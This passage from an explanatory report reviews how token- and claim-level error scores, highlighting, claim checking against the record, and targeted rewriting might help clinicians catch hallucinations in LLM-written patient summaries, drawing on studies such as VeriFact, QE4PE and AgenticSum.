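Suppose a well-calibrated detector gives the claims about the drug, dose and frequency a 2%, 60% and 5% chance of being wrong, respectively. If the errors are independent, the chance that the sentence contains at least one is 1 − 0.98 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 63%. A clinician who sees only that score has good reason to check the sentence but would have to look up all three claims, whereas the claim scores show that the dose is the likely error.

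Claims can also be too small. Suppose the record lists metoprolol 25 mg in the morning and 50 mg in the evening, and the summary reverses the doses. The record supports both "The patient takes 50 mg of metoprolol" and "The patient takes metoprolol in the morning". The error appears only in a claim that keeps the drug, dose and time together, such as "The morning dose of metoprolol is 50 mg".

For this kind of sentence, it is probably best to check claims and highlight words. An LLM would extract each claim and its position in the summary, as in SpanUQ, and a detector would compare the claim with the record. Software could then highlight only the words that would have to change, such as "40" or "mild". None of these studies tested this combination on patient summaries, and it would depend on the LLM extracting every fact. If the LLM left "twice a day" out of the extracted claims, no claim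 score could flag a wrong frequency, but those words would still have token scores.

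## What can a clinician do with word-level scores?

A hospital could use word-level scores to highlight doubtful words for a reviewer, to choose which statements to check against the record, or to tell an LLM which spans to rewrite. Mistakes have different consequences in each case.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | the summary and its scores | the same summary with some words marked | the reader looks up a correct word, and may stop trusting the marks | the error stays in unmarked text, which the reader may check less carefully |
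| Targeted check | the flagged words, the claims they belong to and the record | a verdict on each claim | one unnecessary check | nobody checks the claim |
| Rewriting | the flagged spans, the summary and the record | a new summary | the LLM may delete or distort a correct statement | the error stays in a summary that looks corrected |

A targeted check can tolerate the most false alarms, because software can dismiss many of them before a reader sees them.

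### Do highlights help people find errors?

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers corrected three short programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer saw one program without highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with likely edits highlighted. Six other people had already corrected each program, and the likely edits were the tokens that at least four of them had changed. Both kinds of highlighting covered about 200 characters in total.

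| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests that the corrected program passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster when highlights marked the tokens they were likely to edit than when highlights marked low-probability tokens, but the advantage of likely-edit highlights over no highlights was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed were not significant. Low-probability highlights brought no measurable benefit. They often marked correct code, such as a new variable name, where many other choices would have worked. In a clinical summary, they can likewise mark correct words like "had" where other wording would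 have worked.

The likely-edit highlights were a best case because they came from people who had corrected the same programs. For new summaries, a hospital would have to train a model on clinicians' past edits. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often change names, doses and details of tests, which would be useful training data. But they also reorganise and shorten drafts, so many edits don't correct an error. Clinicians also overlook errors, as in the NYU Langone study that Becker's Hospital Review describes, and a model trained on their edits would learn to leave those errors unmarked.

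*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights with professional translators, who corrected machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. In the main test, 24 translators worked without highlights or with one of three kinds: those based on the translation model's uncertainty, those from a trained error detector, or those marking words that at least two of three other professionals had changed. The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as a negated statement or a changed number. Translators with highlights edited 16–20% more of these errors than those without. Only the uncertainty highlights marked every planted error in both target languages, Italian and Dutch.

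The highlights didn't reliably save time. Two-thirds of the translators given highlights worked more slowly with them than without on the biomedical texts, some taking twice as long. Sarti and colleagues suspect that the highlights in these texts prompted slow checks of terminology. On the social media posts, two-thirds worked faster with highlights. Most translators said the highlights didn't help them find errors, even when the highlights came from other professionals' edits. Translators into Italian edited more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while translators into Dutch edited about a third less. Each combination of highlighting type and language had only three translators, so some of these differences may reflect individual habits.

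No published trial appears to have tested word-level highlights with clinicians who read LLM-written summaries. In the closest study, *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), physicians decided whether to show patients machine-translated discharge instructions from an emergency department. An automatic quality estimate helped them judge when to rely on a translation, but seeing the text translated back into the original language helped them find more of the clinically harmful errors. Unlike a score, which only signals a possible error, a back-translation gives the reader something to compare with the original.

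For the same reason, a highlight may be more useful if it leads to the relevant part of the record. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes an interface that lets clinicians click on a summary sentence to open the source note at the most similar sentence. The 46 clinicians in the study gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. They also liked that it had no permanent confidence marks to interrupt their reading. But the study used synthetic charts and did not measure whether clinicians found more errors. Two of its three authors work for the company Abstractive Health.

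### The risk in unmarked text

In the LLM-written summaries that Xiao and colleagues scored, even a perfect error detector would leave about 98% of the tokens unmarked. Readers may assume that unmarked text is correct, as several of the programmers in the Codex study did. One told the researchers, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted".

The programmers' edits don't show that they neglected the unmarked code, however. With likely-edit highlights, they left 87% of the unmarked tokens unchanged. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that they also left about 87% of those same tokens unchanged when they had no highlights. Across all tokens, the figure without highlights was 79%, but that includes the tokens that were more likely to need a change.

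A simple formula shows how much attention readers can lose before highlights do harm. Suppose a detector marks a share r of the errors, readers find a share m of the marked errors, and they would find a share u of all errors without highlights. Highlights then help only if readers find more than this share of the unmarked errors:

x = (u − r · m) / (1 − r)

In a hypothetical case, highlights mark 30% of the errors in a summary, readers find 90% of the marked errors, and readers without highlights find 50% of all errors. If highlights lowered the share of unmarked errors that readers find from 50% to less than 33%, readers would miss more errors overall than they would without highlights.

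Radiologists have used computer marks on mammograms for much longer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without such marks. With the marks, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings of cancer cases, up from 32.2%. They also made unnecessary recalls in 23.9% of readings of cancer-free cases, up from 16.9%. The software had marked 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases. A 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients, cited in *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, found no benefit from the marks of that era, and radiologists detected a smaller share of cancers with them.

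Highlighting the evidence for a statement can also make readers less critical. In *HoT* (2025), people judged whether LLM answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. With the supporting facts highlighted, they took nearly 25% less time but recognised fewer of the wrong answers, only about 55%.

A reviewer can avoid this risk by reading everything, but that saves little time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports for 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the content. They reported no significant time savings because they still had to check each draft in full.

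### Checking flagged claims against the record

*VeriFact* is an example of a stronger check. It works in three steps:

1. An LLM splits the summary into claims and the patient's notes into facts.
2. For each claim, search software retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best set-ups.
3. The LLM labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and explains why.

In one example, a summary stated that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The notes gave a procedure as the reason, so the system labelled the claim "not supported".

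The researchers tested the system on 13,290 statements from doctor-written and LLM-written hospital courses for 100 patients. A group of 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling them, with three clinicians per statement. The final labels came from majority votes and discussion. The table shows agreement on the LLM-written text.

| Comparison | Claims | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 88.5% | 84.7% |
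| *VeriFact* with the final labels | 88.8% | 92.7% |

The researchers suggest that their system checks facts better than the average clinician. But the final labels combine several clinicians' opinions, which removes some individual mistakes, so a single clinician would probably also agree with those labels more often than with another clinician. The system's figures also come from the settings that performed best on the same data. Most of the agreement is on supported statements, which matter least for finding errors. When at least one clinician chose "not supported", the clinicians agreed only 31–34% of the time.

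A check like this also depends on a complete and accurate record. An old mistake copied from note to note counts as evidence. For the doctors' text, which drew on information outside the available notes, agreement was only about 79%, even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) reports a larger gap for 200 admissions, where its fact-checking process found support in the earlier notes for only 18.8% of the facts in physicians' summaries and about 65% of those in LLMs' summaries. The remaining facts aren't necessarily wrong, but the check would be of little use to a reviewer who had to look at all of them.

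*VeriFact* checks every claim. Word-level scores could reduce that work by selecting which claims to check. The detector from the earlier precision example flags about 2.4 unsupported and 7.1 supported tokens in a typical LLM-written summary. Suppose a second check of these flags confirms 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, independently of the first. The reader sees about 2.1 true and 0.7 false flags, so precision rises from 25% to 75%. Recall falls from 80% to 72%, because the second check rejects some true flags and can't recover anything the detector missed.

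Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used a similar sequence to audit notes from three commercial AI scribes, which write up doctor-patient conversations. Their first stage proposed 13,678 possible errors, and a filter for importance kept 5,898. Two AI models from different families then tried to refute each one, and 618 survived. A physician among the authors checked 21 of the surviving errors and upheld 20, and an independent clinician checked 12 and upheld them all. These samples suggest high precision, but they don't show how many real errors the two models dismissed.

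Selecting claims first makes most sense when the second check is expensive, such as when a clinician does it. The summary in *VeriFact*'s main example contains only 30 claims. If an LLM can check all of them at an acceptable cost, skipping some saves little and risks missing errors in the skipped claims.

### Rewriting only the flagged text

Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, present a system that flags and rewrites whole sentences:

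1. Software uses attention weights to select the most important sentences of the record, and an LLM writes a draft from them.
2. For each sentence in the draft, the system measures the average share of attention on the source. It also asks an LLM whether the record explicitly supports the sentence.
3. It flags the sentence if the LLM finds no support or the attention share is below a threshold.
4. An LLM rewrites the flagged sentences using the shortened record. The check and the rewriting repeat until the attention scores settle, no new sentences get a flag, or the system reaches a limit.

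An LLM judge rated hallucinations in the hospital courses from 1 (none) to 5 (major). The average fell from 2.11 for Llama 3.2 3B, the plain model in the ablation study, to 1.88 for AgenticSum. Completeness rose slightly, from 3.25 to 3.43, but coherence fell from 4.38 to 3.88.

The improvement was larger in human ratings. Piya and Beheshti had 23 participants compare an ordinary draft with AgenticSum's version for each of three clinical notes, and the average severity rating for hallucinations fell from 3.9 to 2.0 on a five-point scale. Only four participants listed an MBBS or equivalent medical degree, and another four had doctorates, which may include some MDs. All three drafts contained hallucinations, so the comparison doesn't show how often the system damages a correct summary.

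The design could cause such damage. The prompt forbids the LLM to use inference or medical knowledge, so it may flag reasonable conclusions that Hegselmann's annotators would have accepted. In the rewriting step, the LLM then has only the shortened record, so it may delete a correct fact if the sentence supporting it was cut.

It is also unclear which part of the system helps most. Adding the component that decides when to stop raised ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference summary, from 11.4 to 21.6, even though that component doesn't change any text itself. Extra rounds of rewriting may explain the gain, but it is surprisingly large. ROUGE-L also doesn't measure hallucinations directly.

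One of the paper's examples shows why rewriting flagged text isn't enough. The note describes a man with depression who had suicidal thoughts and a plan the night before. The draft leaves this out and invents a history of car accidents. AgenticSum removes the accidents, but its summary still doesn't mention the suicidal thoughts, an omission that no word-level score could flag.

### Which scores can a hospital compute?

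The choice of method also depends on how much access the hospital has to a model.

| Method | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Repeated samples, or claim checks such as *VeriFact* | text only |
| Surprisal and PMI | the probability of each token in the finished summary |
| Entropy and energy | probabilities or logits for the whole vocabulary |
| Reverse Probing and AgenticSum's attention score | hidden states or attention weights |

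People outside the company that developed a model can read its hidden states, attention weights and full probabilities only if it is an open-weight model, which they can run themselves. With a closed model, they get only what the company's interface returns. The Stanford pilot, for example, used the closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

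Some commercial interfaces have returned a few token probabilities. In June 2022, Vasconcelos and colleagues requested log-probabilities for five tokens per position from Codex, and Bentegeac and colleagues later used token probabilities from GPT-4o. Access can differ between models and change over time, so a hospital has to check the current documentation for the model it uses. It also needs to know whether the interface can score existing text, because the hospital can't rescore the same summary without the record if it only gets probabilities for newly written tokens.

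A short list of the most probable tokens and their probabilities is enough to calculate the surprisal of any token on the list, but not the entropy of the full distribution. Suppose the top five tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05. The remaining 0.30 could belong to six tokens with 0.05 each or be spread evenly over the rest of a 128,000-token vocabulary, so the entropy could be anywhere from 2.9 to 7.2 bits.

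A hospital can avoid these limits by scoring the finished summary with a separate open-weight model, as Xiao and colleagues did. It could run this model on its own computers. *VeriFact* ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B on one machine with four GPUs. The hospital would still have to test the scores on summaries from its own writing model.
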